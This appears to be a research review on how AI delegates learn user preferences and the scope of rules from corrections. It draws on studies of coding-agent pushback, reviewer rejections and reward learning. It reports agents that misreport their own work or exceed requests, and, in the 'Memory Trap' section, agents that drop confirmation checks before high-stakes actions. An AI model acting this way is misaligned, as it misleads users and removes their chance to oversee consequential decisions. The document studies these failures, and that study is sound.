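It helps to sort objections by what the delegate should remember after the task. Most of the coding examples in the table come from the instructions in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) for a language model that classifies developers' replies. The remark about the prototype is a developer's reply in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), and the one about temporary files is an example in *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

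| Kind of reply | To a calendar delegate | To a coding agent | What to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual repair | "They're in Lisbon, so their 9:00 is my 10:00" | "actually the API uses POST not GET" | The fact, for as long as it is true |
| Failure report | "The invitation never went out" | "I get a 404 now" | The fault, but nothing about the user's tastes |
| Instruction for this task only | "Make it the afternoon, I'm at the dentist" | "No error handling intended during this prototype phase" | Nothing after the task ends |
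| Change of mind | "Actually, let's wait until they've signed" | "on second thought, skip the tests" | The new goal in place of the old one |
| Lasting preference | "I don't take meetings before noon" | "clean temporary files before finishing" | A rule for similar cases |

A reply's wording often doesn't show which kind it is. A developer who writes "skip the tests" may have changed their mind about one feature, or may never want tests for small scripts. "No, move it to the afternoon" could belong in any row except the failure reports. Even a failure report can reflect a preference, since a layout that one person calls broken may look fine to another.

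### How often developers push back

SWE-chat is a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions, as of September 2026. It contains more than 229,000 prompts from 589 developers, who installed a logging tool made by the company Entire.io and let it publish their sessions. Baumann and colleagues had a language model read each prompt along with everything that came before it, and decide whether the developer was pushing back. It chose among four labels:

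- **Correction:** the developer supplies missing information, points out an error or changes the direction of the work.
- **Rejection:** the developer refuses or undoes the agent's work without saying what to do instead.
- **Failure report:** the developer says that the result doesn't work.
- **Non-pushback:** anything else, such as a new task or a question.

In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

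These figures are weak evidence about preferences, because the "correction" label covers factual repairs, one-off instructions, changes of mind and lasting preferences. The labelling instructions also class "change the button color to blue" as routine iteration, although a developer who dislikes the agent's choice of colour might write exactly that. The pushback rate therefore includes many complaints about bugs and leaves out some politely worded preferences. The two topics tied for the highest rate, at 74%, were user interface design, where taste presumably matters a lot, and debugging version-control metadata, where it presumably matters much less.

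Baumann and colleagues also sorted whole sessions by how the developer behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and makes precise technical corrections to how the agent pursues it. Nitpickers accounted for 36.7% of the sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. "Mind changers", who change the goal itself, accounted for 4.6% of those sessions and 8.0% of the others. This is encouraging for learning from corrections, because when the goal stays fixed, the developer's objections are about how to do the work, as are many lasting preferences. But a nitpicker may just be fixing the agent's mistakes.

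Interruptions may reveal more about a developer's preferences than you would expect from their number. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and prepare to carry it out, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. The planned changes don't exist yet at that point, so the developer is probably objecting to the approach rather than a bug.

The labels are fairly unreliable. Two researchers independently labelled 90 prompts and agreed on 89% of them. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83. But the language model that labelled the full dataset matched the researchers' agreed labels on only 67 of 100 prompts, or 79 of 100 when it just had to decide whether a prompt was pushback. A stronger model scored 74 and 83, but cost too much to run on so many long transcripts. If the chosen model mislabels 21% of all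 prompts, the true pushback rate could be as low as about 25% if every error counted an ordinary prompt as pushback, or as high as about 67% if every error missed real pushback. The errors probably largely cancel out, but Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

The sample is also unusual because it consists of early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. If a developer abandons the agent's work entirely, the tool never publishes the session, so some of the worst failures are missing.

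### How much of the pushback is about preferences

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what developers object to. It analyses 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, so its results are not independent of SWE-chat's. A language model searched the sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to a breakdown. The table shows what went wrong in these episodes, and the shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

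| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% |

Tang and colleagues left preferences out of these categories because they thought chat logs could not reliably show them. Some of the broken constraints do look like lasting preferences, though, such as developers' instructions to stop asking for confirmation or to mark a task as done only after they approved it. The developers had already stated these preferences before the agents ignored them, so their objections revealed nothing new.

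The misread requests are more useful for learning tacit preferences. In 44% of them, the developer had left out something important and the agent filled the gap wrongly. One developer asked if a page of memes could be paginated. The agent built infinite scrolling, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. Episodes like this make up about 12% of the total, a rough estimate of how often an objection reveals something the developer wanted but hadn't said. Objections probably reveal lasting preferences less often, since this developer, for example, may have wanted page numbers only on that page.

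The study by Lin and colleagues is the only one of these that counts personal preferences separately. It covers CodeRabbit, an AI tool that reviews proposed code changes and comments on them. They collected 31,073 comments that had received a reply from a developer. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. Among the 17,500 rejections, the reasons were:

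| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred to write the code another way | 18.3% |
| The suggestion was outside the scope of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

In one case of personal preference, CodeRabbit offered to condense repetitive tests into a loop, and the developer answered, "I'd argue that the existing implementation is still human-readable." The reply about the prototype, a deliberate trade-off, looks like an instruction for one task, because the same developer may well want error handling in the finished product. Other trade-offs may reflect a lasting taste for simple code. So preferences account for about 18% of the rejections on a strict count and at most 42% if every trade-off is included.

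These shares may not hold for a delegate. The developers were defending code that they or their colleagues had submitted, whereas a delegate's user objects to the delegate's work. Some developers may also have written "I prefer it this way" just to avoid making a change. They replied to only about 9% of the comments CodeRabbit attached to their code, so the figures leave out the comments they ignored.

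Preferences may become a larger part of what people object to as AI systems make fewer technical mistakes. Over the 25 months that Lin and colleagues studied, invalid suggestions fell as a share of rejections while trade-offs and preferences together rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month, but only the increase in trade-offs was statistically significant on its own. Tang and colleagues found that broken constraints made up a growing share of episodes and faulty code a shrinking one. Their sessions end in April 2026 and the CodeRabbit data in September 2025, and agents have improved since.

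### How often people object in ordinary chat

Objections seem much rarer in general conversation. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took a preliminary sample of 10,000 user messages that followed a model's response. The messages came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. A language model classified about 82% of the messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers checked some of the neutral messages by hand, and 86% of those they checked were new requests unrelated to the previous response.

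Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got a very different result from the same collection. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, they read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the second messages, or 88%. They defined feedback much more broadly. Peng and colleagues told their model to require strong, explicit evidence and to treat an ordinary follow-up question as neutral. Liu and colleagues counted any message that rephrased the request or asked for something the response lacked, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Under that definition, a user can give negative feedback without being annoyed.

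In an earlier study, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) applied the same broad categories to conversations from LMSYS, a site where people try out and compare models. They found 101 pieces of feedback, in about 30% of the conversations. Users repeated or rephrased the request in 37 cases, asked for clarification in 24, said what was wrong and how to fix it in 18, said only that the response was wrong in 13, and praised it in 9. None of these categories separates a preference from an error, since "No, I wanted..." could introduce either.

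### Why the rates should not be pooled

| Study | People | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Developers using Claude Code | Corrections, rejections and failure reports | 45.7% of turns |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers using agents from the command line | Breakdowns shown by quoted pushback | 5 per 100 turns |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers using agents inside a code editor | The same | 13 per 100 turns |
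| Lin and colleagues | Developers answering an AI reviewer | Rejected comments | 56.3% of comments with a reply |
| Peng and colleagues | WildChat users | Explicit criticism | 17% of follow-up messages |
| Liu and colleagues | WildChat users | Any feedback, including requests for more | 88% of second messages |

The definition alone can change the result greatly. Most of the command-line sessions that Tang and colleagues studied came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, yet they report about 5 episodes of breakdown per 100 turns, while Baumann and colleagues report pushback in 45.7%. Tang and colleagues required a quotation to support each breakdown and counted a dispute that ran over several messages as one episode. Baumann and colleagues labelled each message separately and included changes of direction, which don't necessarily mean that the agent made a mistake.

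The task matters too. A developer can run the agent's code, see it fail, and will usually need it fixed before moving on, while someone who gets a mediocre poem from a chatbot can just leave. The users also differ. SWE-chat's developers chose to install a logging tool, whereas many LMSYS users came to test models and had no real task to finish.

People may also object more when they expect it to help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their conversations with a sample from a 2019 chatbot, which had 48 errors in 100 conversations but only 11 pieces of feedback, less than half the rate they found with newer models. An average of all these rates would therefore not describe any actual group of users, and it would be an especially poor guide to delegates that manage calendars or email, because none of the studies covers such a delegate.

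### How a model detects corrections, and where it goes wrong

Researchers used to train special classifiers for this kind of work, but now they usually give a general language model instructions that define each label and include examples. The model reads the user's message with some of the conversation before it and picks a label. People label a small sample by hand to check the model's labels.

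The model needs enough context to identify what the user is objecting to. "I said X, not Y" makes sense only to a reader who has seen the original request. Peng and colleagues gave their model just the previous request, the response and the user's next message. Tang and colleagues gave theirs the whole session, because an objection in the eighth turn may refer to an instruction in the third.

Early results were poor. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a model flagged 134 pieces of feedback, but only 58 were right, and it missed 43 of the 101 that the researchers had found by hand. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini flagged were feedback, but it found only 36% of all the feedback. Current models are considerably better, but several kinds of error don't depend only on how strong the model is.

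**A model can mistake a question for a complaint.** One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labelled this as a request for clarification, though it was more likely a new question. Delegates make the same mistake. In sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, a developer asked a coding agent why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as an objection and changed the format. The developer had to explain that they wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

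A model that labels conversations can substitute its own opinion for the user's. Tang and colleagues used a second model pass to check every episode against the evidence, and it rejected 46% of them. In about two fifths of the rejected episodes, the main problem was that the first pass had criticised something the developer never complained about. In most of the rest, it had relied on events outside the log, for example by assuming that the agent hadn't done a task because the log didn't show it. Peng and colleagues' instructions allow the model to substitute its own opinion in some cases. If a user's message is unclear, the model may judge the quality of the response itself and label the message accordingly. This would be a serious error for a delegate with one user, because it would attribute the model's idea of good work to that user.

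**Treating a justified refusal as a bad response.** Sometimes a user asks for something harmful, the model rightly refuses, and the user complains. A classifier is correct to call the complaint negative, but the complaint doesn't show that the response was bad. Peng and colleagues had a language model check whether refusals were justified, and fixed 572 labels that had wrongly counted against them. These were a tiny share of the roughly 186,000 examples in the final dataset, but fixing them mattered a good deal when they trained a model on the data. Praise can also mislead, since Liu and colleagues noticed that users often praised models for going along with inappropriate requests.

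Three studies gave their models rules for classifying unclear replies. Peng and colleagues told their model to choose "neutral" when in doubt. Lin and colleagues told their model to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer accepted the comment or brought in a colleague. Baumann and colleagues told their model to lean towards pushback if a reply contained words such as "undo", "wrong" or "I said". These rules matter most for vague replies, which people are likely to write when they can't put a preference into words.

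When Peng and colleagues built one of their test sets, two of the researchers read the negative replies and removed any that seemed to reflect personal preference rather than a poor response. This makes sense for a model that judges quality for everyone, but a delegate that serves one person should keep those replies.

Once a delegate has found a real correction, it must decide whether the user meant it to last. In the system built by Zhou and colleagues, a language model looks for a reusable request in the user's message, checks the recent conversation to see what it refers to, and leaves out instructions that concern only the current task. It is harder to tell how far a lasting request extends. In *ProcessPrefBench*, two knowledge workers sorted their own messages, which is valuable because outside labellers can only guess at what the user meant. Even so, a developer who wrote "skip the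 tests" may not have thought about whether they meant today's tests or all of them.

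## How corrections differ from labelled comparisons

The standard methods for training language models on people's preferences take labelled comparisons as input. A delegate that uses these methods has to account for the differences between a paid judge's choice and a user's correction, such as "No, move it to the afternoon."

### How developers make and use comparisons

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that the chip maker NVIDIA released. The team sampled prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations to cover many topics and languages, and two different models answered each prompt. Three to five people then independently compared the answers on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The team discarded a comparison if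 anyone marked both answers as invalid, or if even the three scores that agreed best were more than two points apart. Otherwise, it averaged those three scores.

The developer next fits a reward model, usually a neural network that gives any output a score. For two outputs A and B, the usual assumption is

P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. If A scores two points more than B, judges should choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

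Finally, the developer has the language model write many answers and trains it to produce more like the ones that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

### Who sets the options and who judges

| | Labelled comparison | Correction |
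|---|---|---|
| Who sets the options | The developer, who shows two | The user, from whatever comes to mind |
| Who judges | Usually a paid worker following guidelines | The person who has to live with the decision |
| Where the case comes from | A prompt the developer sampled, sometimes answered by other models | Something the delegate did or proposed |
| What the answer contains | Which output is better, and sometimes by how much | Often a direction, sometimes a reason |
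| Which cases are missing | Situations that the sampled prompts don't cover | Decisions the user tolerated or never saw |
| Whose preferences result | Those of a pool of judges | Those of one user |

Labelling guidelines can replace the judge's taste with the developer's. The people who compared code for *HelpSteer3-Preference* had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established styles. A user who finds comments distracting would judge the same code differently, and their delegate could only learn that from the user.

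Pooling also makes disagreement between people look like a mild preference. Suppose 70% of judges want short emails, 30% want long ones, and all of them are quite sure. The formula gives short emails a lead of 0.85 points, just as it would if every judge slightly preferred them. A model trained on that score will write short emails for everyone. The NVIDIA team discarded strong disagreements partly because they suggested that a task was too subjective. That makes sense for a general reward model, but some of those disagreements may have reflected the personal taste that a delegate needs to learn.

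A delegate could avoid the pooling problem by asking its own user to compare two options. But the user would still only be choosing between options someone else had selected, which limits what their answer can reveal.

### How much one answer can reveal

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, so it takes at least ten comparisons to single out one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions. A correction can carry more because the user picks from many possible replies. In the meeting example, "move" gave 0.62 bits when the user had four options and 0.06 when they had two. But the two options, leaving or moving the meeting, were a poor pair to compare, and a developer who selects the pairs can get more information from each choice.

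*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* includes an experiment on this trade-off, with demonstrations instead of corrections. A simulated robot had to learn a person's reward function, meaning how much they valued each colour of square in a grid. It could ask the person to demonstrate the best route between two points or to choose between two routes, and it always asked the question that it expected to narrow down the possible reward functions most. The researchers gave it ten questions and averaged the results over 50 reward functions. Demonstrations revealed a lot at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons were slower but eventually revealed more. A robot that could use both did best by starting with demonstrations and then switching to comparisons. Presumably, once it knew roughly what the person valued, it could predict their next demonstration but could still find pairs of routes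 where it couldn't predict their choice.

The simulated person in that experiment never made a mistake, but Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, varied the person's reliability, β. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high and less informative when it was low, even if the person was equally reliable at both. An erratic person demonstrating a route chooses among all possible routes and will often pick one that reveals little, whereas the robot can limit a comparison to two routes where the choice would reveal a lot.

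The same reversal happens with the rejected meeting. The table below shows the information in one answer, averaged over all the answers the user might give. In the first case, the user freely chooses to leave, move, decline or shorten the meeting. In the second, the delegate asks them to choose between moving and shortening it, which is the most informative pair of options.

| Reliability of the user's choices | Free reply | Best comparison |
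|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.09 bits | 0.12 bits |
| β = 1 | 0.34 bits | 0.35 bits |
| β = 3 | 1.28 bits | 0.82 bits |

A robot with the wrong estimate of β may therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and nearly random at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed a β of 1 for both chose worse questions and learned less than one that knew the true values. Overestimating β generally did more harm than underestimating it, because a robot that overestimates β treats people's mistakes as firm evidence. The researchers also tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β from each person's earlier answers made their demonstrations more useful but had little effect on their comparisons, which were already close to perfect.

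Neither study tested dialogue. A spoken or typed correction is like a demonstration in that the person chooses from many options, but it is usually easier to give and much vaguer. The results also depend on knowing the person's β. Ghosal and colleagues estimated it by telling people which reward function to pursue, but a delegate can't do that when it is trying to learn the user's preferences.

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) describes a user study that comes closer to conversation. Over 20 rounds, people taught a robot either by choosing between two motions or by commenting on one. They rated the method that used comments better on every attribute. But their ratings of the motions it learned fell between the fifth and tenth rounds, possibly because they became less lenient, so it is hard to say how much more the robot learned from comments.

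### Differences that people don't notice

These calculations all assume that people can see which option is better. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) examines what happens when they can't. Two answers may each win half the time because they are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that hardly anybody notices. The usual formula gives them equal scores in both cases.

Xing's model adds two quantities to the formula:

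log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (r(A) − r(B))

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. The default covers tendencies unrelated to the difference in quality, such as a habit of picking the first answer. Attention plays the same role as β but can vary from one comparison to the next.

Suppose judges choose A 62% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.5. All of these explanations fit:

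| True lead of A over B | Attention | Default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 points | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| None | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 point | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

More labels would measure the 62% more precisely, but they wouldn't show which row is right. Xing proves that whatever scores and levels of attention we assume, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed choices exactly. To separate scores, attention and defaults, a developer needs further assumptions or a different kind of measurement.

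Low attention also makes each label less informative. For small differences, the information in a label grows with the square of attention, so halving attention cuts the information to about a quarter. Suppose A and B differ by one point, and a developer wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. By Xing's bound, the developer needs at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

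Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly worth 2 points, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's flaws are easy to see next to B. The majority picks the better option in every pair, yet a reward model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B above A, because B's wide margin over C outweighs A's narrow margins over B and C.

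Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. No single set of scores could account for the votes, even allowing for chance. But the mismatch was small, and pooling votes from different people on different prompts can produce the same pattern, so uneven attention may not be the cause.

Corrections share much of this problem, although Xing's model covers only comparisons. A user can't object to a flaw they haven't noticed. Users who pay little attention label comparisons nearly at random. In conversation, they say nothing about decisions they could have corrected, and a delegate may take that silence for approval. Corrections also have a default, because leaving a booking alone takes no effort. A user who mildly prefers 15:00 to 14:00 may not bother to type a message. Collecting more corrections would not reveal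 these weak preferences or unnoticed flaws.

When a user does object, though, the delegate knows that the user noticed something, and their words may identify what it was. A bare choice between two outputs doesn't show whether the judge saw the difference that matters. Response times can help a little. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices gave practically no information about how large the difference was (0.0001 bits per choice), while their response times gave 0.035 bits.

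### Turning a correction into a pair

Standard training methods learn from pairs, so the obvious way to use a correction is to record that the user prefers the corrected version to the original. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* calls this kind of feedback "improvement". As the meeting example showed, reducing the user's choice to two options can discard most of the evidence.

The pair consists of two calendars, one with the supplier at 9:00 and one with the supplier at 14:00. It leaves out the options the user passed over, any reason they gave, and the fact that they cared enough to object.

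The pair may also include changes that the user never requested. If the delegate shortens its message to the supplier while moving the meeting, training on the pair will favour short messages as well as afternoon meetings. If the delegate wrote the corrected version, the user may not have checked that it is better.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compared pairs with other ways of using the same edits. They had a language model play a user who edits summaries to suit hidden preferences. A "strong" user applied every preference each time, and a "weak" user applied only some of them. The researchers then trained a summarising model on the pairs, on the edited texts as examples to imitate, or on both. The table shows how much a strong user still had to edit afterwards, relative to the length of the summary.

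| Training | Edits from a strong user | Edits from a weak user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Pairs only | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Edited texts only | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Training on pairs alone was worse than no training when the edits came from a strong user. This may partly reflect a weakness of DPO, since the resulting models tended to repeat themselves. Pairs did somewhat better than imitation when the edits came from a weak user, probably because a half-corrected summary is better than the original but still a poor example to copy. When Misra and colleagues repeated the test with emails, pairs alone did best for both kinds of user. So converting edits into pairs isn't always harmful, but it can discard important information.

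Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, measured how much it helps an assistant to learn what a user wants changed, in addition to whether the user's reply is positive or negative. They trained an assistant on replies from three simulated users, including a student who wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists. The assistant needed an average of 14.1 sessions to adapt when it learned only whether each reply was positive or negative, and 10.3 when it also received hints about what to change. With hints alone it needed 29.7, perhaps because many replies contained no usable hint. A delegate should therefore use any hints a reply contains, but also learn from whether the reply is positive or negative. The simulated preferences were very simple, so the benefit of hints could be larger or smaller with real users.

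Even after the conversion, pairs based on criticism may be better training data than ordinary comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare two answers, mark the passages they disliked and say why. A model then rewrote those passages. The researchers trained models on different kinds of pairs and rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. Training on ordinary comparisons gave a rating of 1465, while training on pairs of original and rewritten text gave 1525 to 1634, depending on how the researchers built the pairs. Marking the passages added only 9% to the time people spent.

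The margins of error were wide, and only four people judged the results, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Two separately written answers differ in many ways at once, whereas a rewritten answer differs from the original mainly in what the person criticised. That similarity can also cause problems. When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on pairs that differed by a single rewritten passage, training sometimes broke down completely. They also point out that such a pair doesn't show how much better the new version is, and that a partly rewritten answer could be worse than the original if its style has become inconsistent.

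### What comparisons do better

Developers can choose which situations a set of comparisons covers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 22% of the comparisons concern code, 20% test languages other than English and 12% concern science, technology and mathematics. Corrections come only from situations that a delegate has already met, and mostly from those it handled badly. If the user's manager has never asked for a Sunday meeting, the user can't have corrected how the delegate handles that request, but a developer can invent the case and ask people about it without waiting for a delegate to make a bad decision.

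Comparisons are also easier to check. Several people can judge the same pair, and a developer can test whether they tend to favour whichever answer comes first. The NVIDIA team found almost no such tendency, and its judges reached a kappa of 0.89, though removing the outliers and the strongest disagreements beforehand had raised that figure. The judges in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues reached only 0.47 on a different version of the measure. Developers can at least measure agreement on comparisons, whereas a delegate can't easily ask its user to reject Tuesday's meeting again to see if they would give the same answer.

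The main advantage of comparisons may be that they reveal preferences between acceptable options. If a user would accept either 14:00 or 15:00, they will probably correct neither, and the delegate may never learn which they prefer. A direct question could quickly settle this. The grid experiment suggests that such questions are most useful once the delegate knows the user's main preferences, though each one takes some of the time the user hoped to save by delegating.

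## From one correction to a rule with the right scope

When the user says "No, move it to the afternoon", the delegate has to decide which other requests the correction covers. The scope of a learned preference is the range of situations it applies to. The table lists four rules the delegate could take from the correction, from narrowest to widest, and shows how it would handle three later requests under each rule.

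| Rule | Same supplier, Thursday at 9:00 | Colleague, 15 minutes, Wednesday at 9:00 | Plumber, Friday at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move this meeting | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| See this supplier only in the afternoon | Move | Accept | Accept |
| Hold all meetings in the afternoon | Move | Move | Accept |
| Keep all mornings free | Move | Move | Move |

All four rules give the same result for Tuesday, so the delegate needs later evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the user also moves the colleague's meeting.

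A delegate overgeneralises when it applies a preference outside its scope, and undergeneralises when it fails to apply one within its scope. Suppose the user wants to keep all mornings free, but the delegate learns only not to book the supplier in the morning. The user will have to make the same correction for the colleague and again for the plumber. This is tiresome, but the user can see the unwanted bookings. Overgeneralisation is harder to notice. If the user only minded morning meetings with the supplier, a colleague's meeting that the delegate needlessly moved to 14:00 looks like any other afternoon meeting.

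The delegate can weigh the two mistakes against each other. If p is the probability that a new request falls within the scope, applying the rule is the better choice when

p > cost of applying it wrongly / (cost of applying it wrongly + cost of wrongly ignoring it)

If wrongly applying a rule is as bad as wrongly ignoring it, the delegate should apply the rule whenever it is more than 50% sure that the rule covers the case. But if an important client can only meet at 9:00, and putting them off would be 20 times as bad as an unwanted morning meeting, the delegate should be more than 95% sure before applying a rule against morning meetings. A delegate can therefore act on a rough guess about scope when little is at stake, but should be much surer when a mistake would be serious.

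### How models misjudge scope

Language models apply preferences both too narrowly and too broadly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested models on unstated preferences that followed from the reason behind a stated one. For example, a user who keeps mornings free to concentrate would presumably also want notifications held until noon. Models did worse on these than on stated preferences, though a reminder in the prompt helped several models. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested whether models could tell that a stored preference was irrelevant to a request. In one setting, people recognized this 86% of the time and models only 6–38% of the time. More capable base models did worse.

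*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied what can follow from an ordinary correction. The researchers gave AI agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the researchers gave it a simulated high-stakes task in which it could find a good reason to check with the user before acting. The table shows how often agents went ahead without checking in everyday situations such as housing, finance and legal matters.

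| Model | No memory | With a transcript of the chore | With its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Liang and colleagues distinguish two points at which an agent can overgeneralise a preference. The agent overgeneralises when it writes a note if the note's wording covers situations in which the conversation doesn't justify acting on the preference. It can also overgeneralise when it reads the note, by acting on the preference in a situation that the wording doesn't cover and the conversation doesn't justify. A transcript preserves exactly what the user said, so an agent that overgeneralises from a transcript must have done so while reading it.

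A model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. One was "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", which omitted the instruction's limit to minor chores. In another version of the experiment, the user asked the agent to "prioritize speed here", but only 32 of 575 notes limited this to the task at hand. More careful wording would not solve the whole problem, because agents given the more narrowly worded notes still took unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for those given the broadest.

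The researchers designed these tasks to expose the failure, so the percentages don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The effect was also small for Fable 5, the strongest model in the table. But the user's request was reasonable, and nothing in it suggested that the agent should stop checking large payments.

### Training a model to respect the limits of feedback

Researchers worked on this problem before agents commonly kept notes. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) considered a user who tells a model, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." If the developer adds this sentence to the model's instructions, the model may also drop emojis from messages to friends.

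Their method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into training data. GPT-4 writes requests to which the feedback applies, and "near-scope" requests that look related but should get the same answer as before. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection. If the feedback is to answer Python questions with code alone, a request for a queue in Python is in scope, a question about C++ libraries is near-scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution is unrelated. The model answers all of these, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training combines three terms:

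loss = DPO on in-scope pairs + λ₁ × imitation of old answers to unrelated requests + λ₂ × imitation of old answers to near-scope requests

The first term trains the model to prefer its revised answers. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, keep its behaviour elsewhere as it was.

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on a small model. In the table, the first score measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much its behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply, and should be close to 0.

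| Method | Improvement where feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Asking the model to reason first halved the unwanted change, but the model also followed the feedback less where it should have. C3PO balanced the two much better. However, the feedback in these tests was meant to make clear where it applied, as "to my boss" does and "Move it to the afternoon" doesn't. To write near-scope examples for that second correction, GPT-4 would have to guess whether the user minds meeting a colleague at 9:00, which is what the delegate doesn't know.

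### Learning from similar cases

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* offers a way to limit scope without stating it. Its framework, PRELUDE, treats each edit as the result of a hidden preference that a model can describe in words. The algorithm that implements it, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. The user supplies an article to summarise or notes to turn into an email.
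2. CIPHER represents the text as a list of numbers and finds the one or five past texts with the most similar numbers.
3. If it has found several, a language model combines the preference descriptions stored with them into one.
4. The model writes the summary or email to suit that description.
5. The user edits the result. The cost is the number of tokens, meaning words or parts of words, that they insert, delete or replace.
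6. If the user changed almost nothing, CIPHER stores the description it used. Otherwise, it asks the model what preference would explain the edits and stores the answer with the new text.

A preference learned from one text therefore applies to whatever resembles that text.

The researchers tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. The user's hidden preference depended on the source of the text, which CIPHER wasn't given. For instance, the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and tweets with emojis for scientific paper abstracts. The table shows how much the user edited in total over the 200 rounds of each task.

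| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all texts, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for all texts, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference given | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The two methods that used one preference for everything overgeneralised on summaries, causing 35% and 20% more editing than no learning, because a bullet-point rule makes a children's story worse than a neutral style would. But they helped with emails, perhaps because the hidden email styles had more in common.

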